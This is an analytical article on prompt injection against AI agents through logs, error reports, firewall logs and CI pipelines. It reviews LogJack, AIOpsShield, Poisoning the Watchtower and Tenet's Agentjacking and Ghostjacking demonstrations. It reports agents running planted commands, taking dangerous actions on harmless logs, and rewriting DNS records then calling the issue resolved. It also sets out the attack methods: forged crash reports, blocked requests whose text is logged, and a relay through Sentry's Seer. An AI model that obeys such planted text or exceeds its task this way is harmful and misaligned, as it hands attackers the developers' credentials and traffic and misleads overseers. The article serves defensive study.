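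Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield sits between it and the telemetry. When an entry fits a template, the software replaces the untrusted part with a neutral label. For the customer called "Please Ring Twice", the theatre's agent would read something like this:

`TicketError: expected first name and surname, got Name#12`

The same value always gets the same label, so the agent could still notice that one customer had caused forty errors. The original entry stays in the log, where engineers can read it.

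The method relies on three properties of AIOps work. An application produces a limited range of telemetry, which the defender can list in advance. The entries are structured enough for a program to find the text that came from outsiders. That text contributes so little to a diagnosis that the agent can do without it.

The setup produced templates for three test applications: 84 for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the researchers then repeated the attacks, none succeeded.

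That result is less independent than it looks, because AIOpsShield used AIOpsDoom's tools to find the fields that needed protection, and the researchers then attacked with AIOpsDoom. An attack that reaches only the fields the tool can find will fail once the defender has covered them. The trials show that the replacement works where a template exists, but a different attacker might find a field that the setup missed. Pasquini and colleagues think this is unlikely if the defender is thorough, because the defender can read the source code and add entry points by hand. That is a reasonable point, but the defender would also need to repeat this work as the application changes.

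Other forms of cleaning have worked less well. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested language models that summarize security logs and recommend responses. Sanitizing the logs cut the average success rate of injections from 26.6% to 13.2%. The attacks and tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable with AIOpsShield's. Security logs may also be harder to sanitize, since an attacker's own words can be part of the evidence an analyst needs.

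To measure how much AIOpsShield hinders useful work, Pasquini and colleagues gave the Flash agent 12 tasks from AIOpsLab, three times each, with no attack under way. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the test was narrow. Judging by their names, the 12 tasks involve only two faults, a misconfigured port and an unregistered database user. An agent can diagnose both without knowing what any customer typed. In five of the tasks, the agent failed every time even without AIOpsShield, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any loss in performance. A later paper, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), reports that AIOpsShield blocked the attacks "without hurting normal performance". That is true of the tests, but the paper doesn't mention how little they covered.

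This matters more for coding agents than for the agents in the study. Many bugs in application code appear only with particular input, and the input is then the best clue. The ticket printer failed because a customer's name had three words, and replacing the name with `Name#12` hides this. The agent could perhaps work out the problem from the rest of the message, but in other cases the label would remove the only useful evidence. Pasquini and colleagues note that many uses of language models require untrusted text, but they didn't test how far this applies to debugging.

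The researchers acknowledge other limits of AIOpsShield. Some telemetry may have too little structure for a template to capture. The templates can also contain mistakes, since a language model writes them, so the researchers recommend that a person check them. AIOpsShield also covers only text that comes in through the application's public interface. It would not catch a malicious tool that someone had installed for the agent, or a misleading warning that a dependency's developer had written into the build output.

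## How different models treat instructions found in logs

When an outsider's text reaches an agent, the outcome depends heavily on which language model the agent uses. The AIOpsDoom trials covered only two models, both from OpenAI. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) compared eight models from seven developers on one set of planted log entries. The share of trials in which a model tried to run the planted command ranged from 0% to 86.2%.

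### How the LogJack tests worked

LogJack consists of 42 log items that Shah wrote by hand and stored among realistic log content in a real Amazon cloud account. Thirty-two contain a planted instruction, and the other ten are harmless controls that describe ordinary errors or incidents that staff have already resolved.

| Category | Planted instruction | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|
| General cloud logs | 13 | 4 |
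| Stored error reports | 6 | 2 |
| CI build output | 6 | 2 |
| Logs of small programs that run on demand | 4 | 2 |
| Records of activity in the cloud account | 3 | 0 |

Most of the planted instructions would have given an account extra permissions, sent data out, changed a setting or created something in the account. Six would have run the attacker's code on the machine, which is usually the most serious outcome.

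Each model acted as a debugging assistant with three tools for reading records and two for running commands. Shah's test program intercepted every command, so none ran. It ended the conversation at the first dangerous command, because its reply would have affected what the model did next.

Shah used three system prompts, the standing instructions that a product's maker gives the model. The "active" prompt said the assistant could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that it should report its findings and not make any fixes, while the "encouraged" prompt told it to apply any fix it identified. Under each prompt, every model received every item five times, making 160 trials with planted instructions and 50 with harmless logs.

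The main measure is the hijack rate, the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

### Hijack rates

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with each result.

| Model | Fixes allowed ("active") | Fixes forbidden ("passive") |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 86.2% (79.9–91.2) | 30.0% (23.0–37.7) |
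| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 53.8% (45.7–61.7) | 1.9% (0.4–5.4) |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 52.5% (44.5–60.4) | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (Alibaba) | 33.1% (25.9–41.0) | 0.6% (0.0–3.4) |
| Devstral 2 123B (Mistral) | 15.6% (10.4–22.2) | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 11.9% (7.3–17.9) | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8.8% (4.9–14.2) | 0.6% (0.0–3.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) |

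Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command in 160 trials, but its true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the model would have about a 20% chance (0.99¹⁶⁰) of avoiding the command in all 160 trials. At a true rate of 2.28%, that chance drops to 2.5% (0.9772¹⁶⁰). A 95% interval conventionally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which gives Shah's upper limit of 2.3%.

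Even that limit is probably too low for log entries in general. The calculation treats the 160 trials as independent, but they were 32 items repeated five times, and a model often did the same thing each time. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one obvious attack in all five trials and obeyed a disguised one in all five. If the repeats always agreed, the test would in effect have only 32 trials, and a score of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%.

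Six of the eight models tried to run the attacker's code under the active prompt. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 trials, GPT-4o in 22, Devstral in 15, Qwen in 8 and Kimi in 5. Neither Claude model did so under any prompt. Most of the other six tried more often under the encouraged prompt, with GPT-4o rising to 28 trials, but Llama fell to 19, which Shah doesn't explain.

Forbidding fixes was a simple and effective protection for every model except Llama, although it also stops the agent from repairing anything. The ban kept Llama from running dangerous commands on its own initiative, but often failed to stop it from following instructions planted in the logs. In control trials with harmless logs, Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials under the active prompt and in none under the passive prompt, which forbids fixes. With planted instructions, it ran the forbidden command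 in 48 of 160 trials despite the ban.

Shah acknowledges several limits. One person wrote all the items and sorted them into obvious, disguised and obfuscated by personal judgment, so another tester might have sorted them differently. The program recognized dangerous commands by matching text patterns that Shah had not validated. The tools accepted any command, whereas real products may restrict what an agent can run, so Shah regards the results as an upper bound on the harm to more restricted agents. The paper also gives no separate rates for the five categories, so it can't show whether models follow instructions in CI output more or less often than those in other logs.

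### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Shah also counted how often each model detected the attack, and how often it ran any dangerous command, planted or not. These are the results under the active prompt.

| Model | Detected the attack | Any dangerous command, planted items | Any dangerous command, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 88.1% | 2% |
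| GPT-4o | 9% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 9% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 10% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 detected more attacks than Sonnet 4.6, but it ran the planted command in 14 trials and Sonnet never did. Kimi K2.5 detected the attack in 34 trials and ran the planted command in 19, so it did neither in at least 107 of the 160 trials. Evidently, a model can recognize an attack and still carry it out, or not carry it out but never mention it. The paper doesn't explain how Shah scored detections, and a model may have recognized signs of an attack without writing about them.

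Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified an item as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest, which would have changed a live setting. The hijack rate counts only exact matches, so it excludes edited commands like this one. Gemini ran some dangerous command in 88.1% of trials, compared with a hijack rate of 53.8%, so the hijack rate alone may understate the risk for models that adapt the commands they read.

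Sonnet's 19.4% is harder to interpret because Shah found that the model had come up with these commands itself. Shah believes that the planted text influenced them. The controls partly support this, since Sonnet ran nothing dangerous in 50 trials with harmless logs. But those logs described different faults, and some of the faults in the attack logs may have called for a risky repair even without the planted text. Opus, by contrast, ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on planted ones. A clearer test would give the model the same log entry with and without the planted sentence.

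### Acting on harmless logs

Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the control trials, which contained no attack. Some of these trials used reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs staff had already made, and Shah included them to see whether models would repeat old steps. For example, if a theatre's log records that an engineer cleared a stuck queue of bookings on Tuesday, an agent that treats the entry as an instruction might clear the queue again on Friday, when it is full of genuine orders.

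Shah describes this as a difference in whether a model treats operational text as information or as instructions. The tendency to treat it as instructions is separate from resistance to attack, and a company would need to fix it even if outsiders could never write to its logs. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most of the planted commands but still ran dangerous commands in 18% of the harmless trials.

Before running a planted command that would have widened an account's permissions, Devstral wrote, "The resolution is documented in the logs." It ran the command in all five trials. The model treated the instruction's appearance in a log as evidence that someone had approved it.

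### What input filters caught

Shah passed everything the agents read through several commercial and open-source filters meant to detect injected instructions. The filters recorded what they flagged but didn't block anything, so they had no effect on the hijack rates. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack items, the most obvious one. Google's Model Armor flagged none. A classifier from the security company ProtectAI flagged one, but it also flagged one of the ten harmless items, so it did no better than guessing. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect tool results.

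The likely reason is that the surrounding log text makes a planted instruction look like ordinary operational material. The detectors in the AIOpsDoom study did little better. When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its rewards program doesn't cover bypasses of its AI safety filters, however serious.

### When the model only writes a summary

Some agents read logs but cannot run commands. *Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, tested whether outsiders could still mislead a model that helps security staff by sorting events, summarizing them or recommending a response. In these tests, the attacker sent something hostile, such as an attempt to break into a database through a web form, and added text to make the record of it look harmless.

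The researchers used one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and tried four kinds of planted text: explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of official output, and text that looked encoded. They combined each kind with three tasks and four levels of defence, which gave 48 conditions. For each condition, they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks.

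Neither overt instructions nor encoded-looking text ever got the model to classify an attack as harmless. These results are a useful control because they show that the model reliably recognized the underlying attacks when the added text had no effect. The other two kinds of added text worked much better.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and fixed answers |
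|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classifying, imitated output | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarizing, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarizing, imitated output | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommending, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommending, imitated output | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Labelling means marking each field of the log entry and telling the model that the contents are untrusted data. The keyword filter then removes phrases that look like injected instructions, and the fixed-answer defence lets the model choose only from a few set responses.

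Fixed answers did best on average across all the conditions, cutting the success rate of planted text by more than half, to 11.8%. But half of those conditions used text that hardly ever worked. For the two effective kinds of text, fixed answers cut the average success rate from about half to just under a quarter, and the keyword filter did about as well. In classification, fixed answers also let through more false claims of authority than labelling alone did. The researchers think a claim of authority can make the model more likely to choose "harmless" when it has to pick from a short list.

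Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. With no defence, imitated output succeeded in 96% of cases. In those cases, the model left the attack out of its summary, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. None of the summaries explicitly labelled the event as harmless, so software that checked for a false "harmless" label would have missed them all.

These figures describe one small, old model reading artificial logs, and the study shows that such results can date quickly. It also tested a simulated analyst based on earlier published findings. The simulation predicted that open orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification without a defence, but the actual rate was zero.

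### What newer models' system cards cover

All of LogJack's models have newer successors. The September 2026 system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which describe the models' capabilities and safety tests, both report extensive tests of indirect prompt injection. Neither card mentions a test that uses logs, error reports or build output, though both cover hostile text in tool output more generally. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists tool responses and code repositories among the ways injected instructions can reach an agent.

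OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate of indirect prompt injection attacks in the company's own tests fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests, one on search and function calls, because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

Both developers also use a set of about 1,800 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems. The attacks cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The figures below are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

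| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The comparison between companies is approximate because they reported slightly different sets of attacks and ran the models with different safeguards. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.3% in the coding scenarios and zero in tool use.

Those attacks were fixed in advance, as LogJack's were. Anthropic also reports results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used to test it, with 200 attempts at each. Its success rates are far higher. "Probes" are Anthropic's own filters, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

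| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic calls this test "highly permissive" because a real attacker wouldn't normally know the exact task or get hundreds of attempts. Even so, a low score against fixed attacks, such as Sonnet 4.6's zero in LogJack, is little evidence of how a model would do against an attacker who can practise. The probes' results also suggest that filters on tool output can help considerably, although Anthropic doesn't report how they perform on log entries.

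Claude Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper than Opus models, but Sonnet 4.6 resisted better than Opus 4.6 in LogJack, and Sonnet 5 resisted better than Opus 5 in the coding test. These results don't fit the conclusion Pasquini and colleagues drew from their two models, that more capable models are safer.

The way Anthropic deploys its models explains part of the pattern in the coding test. When a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the harder test, and attacks succeeded only on those requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and zero successes in that many requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.13%, by the same calculation as before. However, the requests that the classifier didn't flag may have carried weaker attacks. A developer who asks an agent to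 debug a login failure could therefore get a less resistant model than the one they chose, if the logs look enough like an attack to trigger the switch.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers that section in its review of the card.

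## Forged error reports and security events: the Agentjacking and Ghostjacking demonstrations

AIOpsDoom and LogJack tested attacks on systems that the researchers had set up themselves. In June 2026, however, the start-up Tenet Security reported that it had sent false error reports through Sentry's live service and that coding agents at other organizations had run its test code. Tenet named the technique Agentjacking. In August it demonstrated similar attacks through Cloudflare and Datadog under the name Ghostjacking.

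Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and published its findings on 9 June in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026). The validation period ended on 17 June, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the company's commercial launch the same day. Tenet sells software meant to detect and stop dangerous behaviour by AI agents as it happens, so it profits if customers conclude that agents need watching. Its two founders also know the field, having earlier built Cisco's research team for AI defence, according to SecurityWeek's *Tenet Security Emerges From Stealth With $6 Million Seed Funding*. The figures are Tenet's own, and Tech Jacks Solutions found no second source when it tried to corroborate the main ones.

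### Why the keys are public

Customers' browsers need a company's Sentry key to report crashes, so the key can't be secret. According to Sentry's page *Data Source Name (DSN)*, the keys are safe to keep public because they only let the holder submit events, not read anything. On the same page, Sentry acknowledges some risk of abuse.

Sentry's users had asked about forged events before. In an old forum thread, *DSN private/public*, one person replied that the worst case was somebody "sending events to your account". In another, *Client-side logging and security*, a user worried that a malicious visitor could forge reports. Sentry replied that there was "not realistically anything we can do to prevent that", and that any key used in a customer's browser carries the same risk. A company could revoke an abused key and issue a new one.

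That was sensible while the readers were engineers. A forged crash report might waste an engineer's time, but the engineer would probably not follow strange instructions in it.

Connecting an agent increased the potential harm, even though the key still only permits writing. Sentry's MCP server now passes what strangers write, as Sentry's own output, to an agent that can open the company's files and run commands. A stranger may therefore be able to get the agent to do these things.

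Crash reporting has to accept reports from strangers, and the agent has to see crashes to help debug them. Sentry's MCP server only supplies text, and the agent runs the command through separate access that the developer has given it. A security reviewer who examined each connection separately could approve both the intake of reports and the agent's access to them.

### From a false crash to a running command

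Suppose a stranger uses the theatre's key to report a crash that never happened. Sentry stores the report with the genuine ones. When a developer later asks a coding agent to deal with the unresolved errors, the agent fetches them all, and the false report contains what looks like Sentry's own advice on resolving the problem. If the agent follows that advice, it runs a command on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions.

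In Tenet's tests, the command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet controlled. According to The Hacker News (2026), a hostile package could have exposed login details for code repositories, the addresses of private projects and any secrets in the developer's settings. Hackread reports that the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026) reports that the test code also reached a Codex agent working in a sandbox (an isolated environment) inside a CI pipeline.

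An Agentjacking report describes an event that didn't occur, whereas the log entries in the AIOpsDoom trials were accurate records of real requests. The sender also controls nearly all of the report. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* lists the message, stack trace, user information and breadcrumbs among the parts an outsider can fill in. This is a problem for a defence like AIOpsShield, which keeps the program's wording and replaces the outsider's. A forged crash report contains no wording from the program, and a real crash report from a customer's browser arrives by the same route, in the same fields.

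Tenet also told agents in their system prompts to treat tool output as untrusted, but the agents still ran the code. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, gave an explanation similar to the one Pasquini and colleagues had given for their own results. In his account, the agent encounters what looks like a real problem and reasons its way to a fix. By then it treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data doesn't seem to apply.

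Sternberg's explanation is plausible, but the tests do not show why the agents acted as they did. The explanation is consistent with LogJack, where forbidding fixes worked well for almost every model. A ban on fixes is easy to apply because a model can check whether its next action would change something. A warning about untrusted data requires the model to identify which of its conclusions came from that data, which it seems to do poorly.

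### What the June figures count

Three of Tenet's numbers measure different things, but news coverage repeated them so often that they came to look like parts of one result.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organizations | Those with a public Sentry key that an outsider could use to submit events | Whether any agent reads the events |
| More than 100 | Agents, or organizations with agents, that ran Tenet's test code | How many agents read a false report and did nothing |
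| 85% | Successful attempts to make an agent run the code | How many attempts there were, and where |

CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the 2,388 organizations as "exposed", which is fair if it means only that a stranger could send them false error reports. They are not victims, and many may not have been vulnerable. Publishing the key is normal practice, and the attack also needs an agent connected to Sentry, permission for that agent to run commands, and a developer who asks it about errors while the false report is open.

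The second figure is better evidence of harm because it counts cases in which code ran. But the accounts differ on what was counted. Tenet Security's summary refers to more than 100 agents, Hackread to assistants at more than 100 organizations, and SiliconANGLE to more than 100 enterprise environments. These counts are not interchangeable, because one company can run many agents and Tenet Security includes independent developers among those affected. All the accounts agree that those affected varied widely. The largest was a company worth about $250 billion.

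Secondary accounts disagree about what the 85% success rate measures. The Hacker News ties it to tests against more than 100 organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* presents it as a result across the most popular agents. Pinggy applies it more narrowly, to how often the agent ran the code even though the system prompt had told it to distrust tool output. Tenet Security's own summary gives the number of agents but no success rate.

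The percentage is also hard to read as a rate across outside organizations, because Tenet needed to know about failures as well as successes to calculate it. Someone who sends a false report from outside learns of a success when the test code reports back, but hears nothing if an agent reads the report and ignores it, or if the company has no agent. Tenet could have seen failures on its own machines or at cooperating organizations, but hardly at companies that didn't know about the test.

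In its summary, Tenet Security also doesn't say who agreed to the "controlled testing" behind the 85% figure. According to HEAL Security, the test package checked for sensitive material and the sizes of certain settings files, then sent the results to Tenet under a heading that identified it as a security scan and responsible disclosure. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports Tenet's assurance that it collected limited metadata and did not steal secrets.

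A heading like that would be most useful to somebody who came across the traffic unexpectedly, which suggests that at least some of the organizations had not agreed beforehand, though Tenet may have labelled all of its traffic routinely. If they hadn't agreed, the confirmed cases are unusually realistic evidence, since nobody had arranged the agents' permissions for a test. Tenet would also have run code on other people's machines without permission, however little the code did.

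### Ghostjacking: an attack inside a blocked request

Tenet presented the second round of work on 9 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Tenet had reported these findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June.

In the Cloudflare case, the attacker needs no key. Many companies use Cloudflare's firewall to block requests to their websites that look malicious and log them for staff to review. The log keeps some of the sender's text word for word, so anyone on the internet can write to it by sending a request that the firewall will block. Tenet told SecurityWeek that this block is how the attack gets in (*‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*).

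In the demonstration, the planted text is made to look like a security scanner's finding. When someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the supposed finding and acts on it by editing the company's DNS records, which determine where the company's web traffic and email go. Both can then go to the attacker, and the agent reports the issue as resolved. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the agent could read the logs through one connection and change settings through another. An agent with only Cloudflare's read-only role couldn't have changed the records.

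The Datadog case is closer to the original one. Datadog also issues keys for use in web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them in public. Like Sentry's, these keys are visible in a visitor's browser because they have to work there, though some reports call them "leaked". An outsider can use one to file a false, urgent-sounding alert. In Tenet's demonstration, Claude Code investigated the alert, ran the planted command and gave away cloud credentials.

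Tenet's search found at least 48 organizations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine began its coverage by describing half of the Fortune 500 as vulnerable, apparently because 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company can use either service without letting an agent rewrite DNS records because of a log entry.

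### Ninety percent for a model that scored zero

SC Media reports that the Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In LogJack, the same model did not run the planted command in any of 160 trials.

Chance can't explain the gap between the Tenet and LogJack results. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet's result as nine times out of ten. If that means only ten trials, the true rate could be from roughly 55% to nearly 100%. Even the more cautious upper limit for LogJack, about 11%, is far below that range.

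The two tests differed in several ways that could account for it. Shah gave every model the same attacks, whereas Tenet was trying to make one attack work against a particular product and could presumably keep whichever version succeeded. Tenet also experimented with having one AI agent devise an attack on another. In a laboratory test with two separate sessions, the attacking agent used each refusal to improve its next attempt until one worked. SecurityWeek doesn't connect this experiment to the 90% figure, but a fixed set of attacks leaves out this kind of refinement.

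The harmful action was also different. LogJack's planted instructions included running an attacker's code and granting extra permissions, which a model may have learned to avoid. Here the action was editing a DNS record, which is routine website maintenance, and the agent had been asked to deal with security findings. A model that refuses an unfamiliar download might still make such a change.

The 90% has limits of its own, since it covers one model, now replaced, in one setup and on one task.

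### A false remedy repeated by Sentry's own agent

The August demonstration on Sentry added a second agent, Seer, which is Sentry's own analysis agent. Seer examines errors and suggests causes and fixes, and a coding agent can receive its analysis over MCP. According to SC Media, when Cursor requested information about the false error, Seer read the report, accepted the remedy inside it and returned an analysis that presented the remedy as its own finding. Cursor then acted on the analysis and ran the code.

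Tenet calls this "agent-to-agent lateral movement", borrowing the term for breaking into one computer and using it to reach the next. The comparison is loose because the attacker never controlled Seer, which worked normally but from false evidence.

Seer's analysis makes the origin of the advice much harder to recover, though. When the name "Please Ring Twice" ended up in the theatre's error message, the customer's words were still there, and a careful reader might have spotted them. In the analysis, Seer wrote the sentence recommending the remedy. A label naming Seer as the author would be accurate, but it would hide the problem unless it also recorded what Seer had read. A developer who distrusts raw error reports might well accept the same advice from Seer's analysis.

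Single agents in the AIOpsDoom study also presented planted claims as their own diagnoses. With two agents, a summary that might mislead a human reviewer goes directly to a second agent that can act on it. Tenet has shown that this relay can happen, but the coverage includes no success rate.

### Who should fix it

According to Hyrax's *Agentjacking* (2026), Sentry acknowledged the problem on the day Tenet reported it. Sentry declined to change the underlying design, which it called "technically not defensible", and noted that model companies run middleware (software that inspects text on its way to the model) against such attacks. Sentry also added a content filter that blocks one particular string. Callahan's *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (2026) dates the filter to 12 June at the latest, and Hackread identifies the string as text from Tenet's own test.

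Sentry has a good case that it can't easily screen out forged reports. Forged and real crash reports both come from strangers' devices, with the same public key. Requiring proof of identity could work for reports from a company's own servers but not for those from customers' browsers. Sentry also can't delete everything that resembles an instruction, because genuine error messages often contain instructions. For example, a program that can't find a component will often print the command that installs it.

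The argument is weaker for what Sentry sends out. Sentry knows that an event arrived through a public key, and it writes the MCP server that delivers the event to agents. It could clearly mark the outsider's text and prevent it from looking like Sentry's own guidance. Marking would probably help unevenly, as labelled fields did in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, but Sentry may be able to reduce the problem even though it can't eliminate it. In the relay, Sentry also can't leave the problem to the companies that make agents, because Seer is Sentry's own agent.

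VPNCentral notes that Sentry describes its MCP service as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop. If a developer has to approve each command, the attack works only if the developer also accepts the false remedy. But the command appears to follow from Sentry's advice and comes up during a task the developer requested, and the developer may already have approved many others.

Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek carries a statement from Datadog or Cloudflare about the attacks, or from Anthropic, OpenAI or Cursor's maker about responsibility for them. Tenet told SC Media that it had reported everything and that whatever could be fixed had been fixed before the talk. It described what remained as "a design reality the platforms acknowledge cannot be closed at their end". This is Tenet's summary of the platforms' views, and it supports Tenet's own conclusion.

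Some evidence supports Sentry's suggestion to use middleware. Anthropic's probes are filters of this kind, and they stopped most of the automated attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1. But enough still got through that an attacker who can keep trying has a fair chance of succeeding.

Tenet argues for placing controls on the agent itself, to be applied when it is about to act. In its view, conventional security tools look for unauthorized behaviour and this attack contains none. The Hacker News quotes Tenet as saying that "there is nothing malicious to detect". The developer connected the agent to Sentry, and the agent fetched a report as it was supposed to, then ran a command with permissions it already had.

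Tenet's advice to customers contradicts the strongest version of this claim. Its first recommendation, as listed by Infosecurity Magazine, is to deny agents outbound network access by default, which Tenet says would stop both the download and the data leak. This is an old and ordinary measure, and Tenet's free configuration for Claude Code and Cursor includes it, along with human approval for commands. So existing controls can stop the attack on Sentry's users if companies apply them to agents, which many evidently had not done.

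The Cloudflare case supports Tenet better. The agent contacts no unfamiliar server and does the damage with a permitted change made through Cloudflare's own interface. A network rule that allows the agent to manage Cloudflare would also allow the hijacking. Preventing it requires judging whether the particular change makes sense, which neither the firewall nor the log can do. The case doesn't show whether Tenet's product can do so reliably.

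Other companies have also drawn conclusions that suit their products. Hyrax, which sells automated code review, argues that reviewing the agent's code before merging it is the most durable check. Such a review could catch a harmful change to a program, but in Tenet's tests the command ran during the investigation, before there was any code to review.

Sternberg told TechSpective that he doesn't disagree with Sentry's assessment, but he doesn't think it excuses anyone. He compared the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took a long time to agree on who was responsible for what. Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with an error report, and Anthropic doesn't know enough about a customer's business to tell a legitimate package from a malicious one. The company using the agent, however, can find out who can write to each source the agent reads,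 and it decides what the agent may do, so it can reduce the risk without waiting for the vendors to agree.

### Evidence of criminal use

Tenet's reports and the press coverage from June to August 2026 contain no documented case of a criminal using either technique. In June, CPO Magazine said it was unclear whether anyone had exploited Agentjacking outside research. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote of "active exploitation" continuing through 21 June, but the only research it relied on was Tenet's. The code that ran at more than 100 organizations, or on more than 100 agents, was Tenet's test package.

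This coverage doesn't rule out a case in the autumn, and a lack of reports is weak evidence that no attack occurred. A successful attack would leave an ordinary-looking error report and a package that the developer's own tools had installed. An investigator who discovered weeks later that credentials had been stolen would have little reason to look for the cause in the error tracker, particularly if the agent had already marked the error as resolved.

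## Agents inside build pipelines: issue text, pull requests and CI output

In Tenet's demonstrations, a false report had no effect until someone asked an agent to investigate it. But agents in build pipelines often start automatically, such as when a stranger opens an issue and the project's CI service launches an agent to read it. In February 2026, an intruder published an unauthorized release of Cline, a popular open-source coding agent, using a credential that had probably leaked through such a pipeline.

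### What a pipeline agent holds and reads

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish GitHub actions that run their coding agents inside a workflow. Projects use them to sort new issues, review proposed changes and repair failing tests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's.

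The agent runs on the build machine, often with shell access. It usually has a repository token, issued to the workflow by GitHub, that lets it post comments and, depending on the settings, change code. The job also needs an API key for the model. Credentials for publishing releases normally belong to a different job, though that separation can fail.

Much of what the agent reads comes from other people, including issues, comments, pull request descriptions and the changed files. It may also read instruction files stored in the project, and an agent that repairs builds reads the failed job's log, including any test output. On a public project, anyone with a free account can supply most of this.

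### How Cline lost a publishing token

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the agent could run shell commands. *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that the workflow also copied the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. The security company Aikido had publicly described this kind of mistake less than three weeks before Cline added the workflow.

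Cline had restricted the triage job. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it had direct access to was the key for Anthropic's models. The weak point was the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files so that later builds needn't fetch them again. The triage job shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Code running in the triage job could therefore plant files that the publishing job would load, and the publishing job had access to the publishing tokens.

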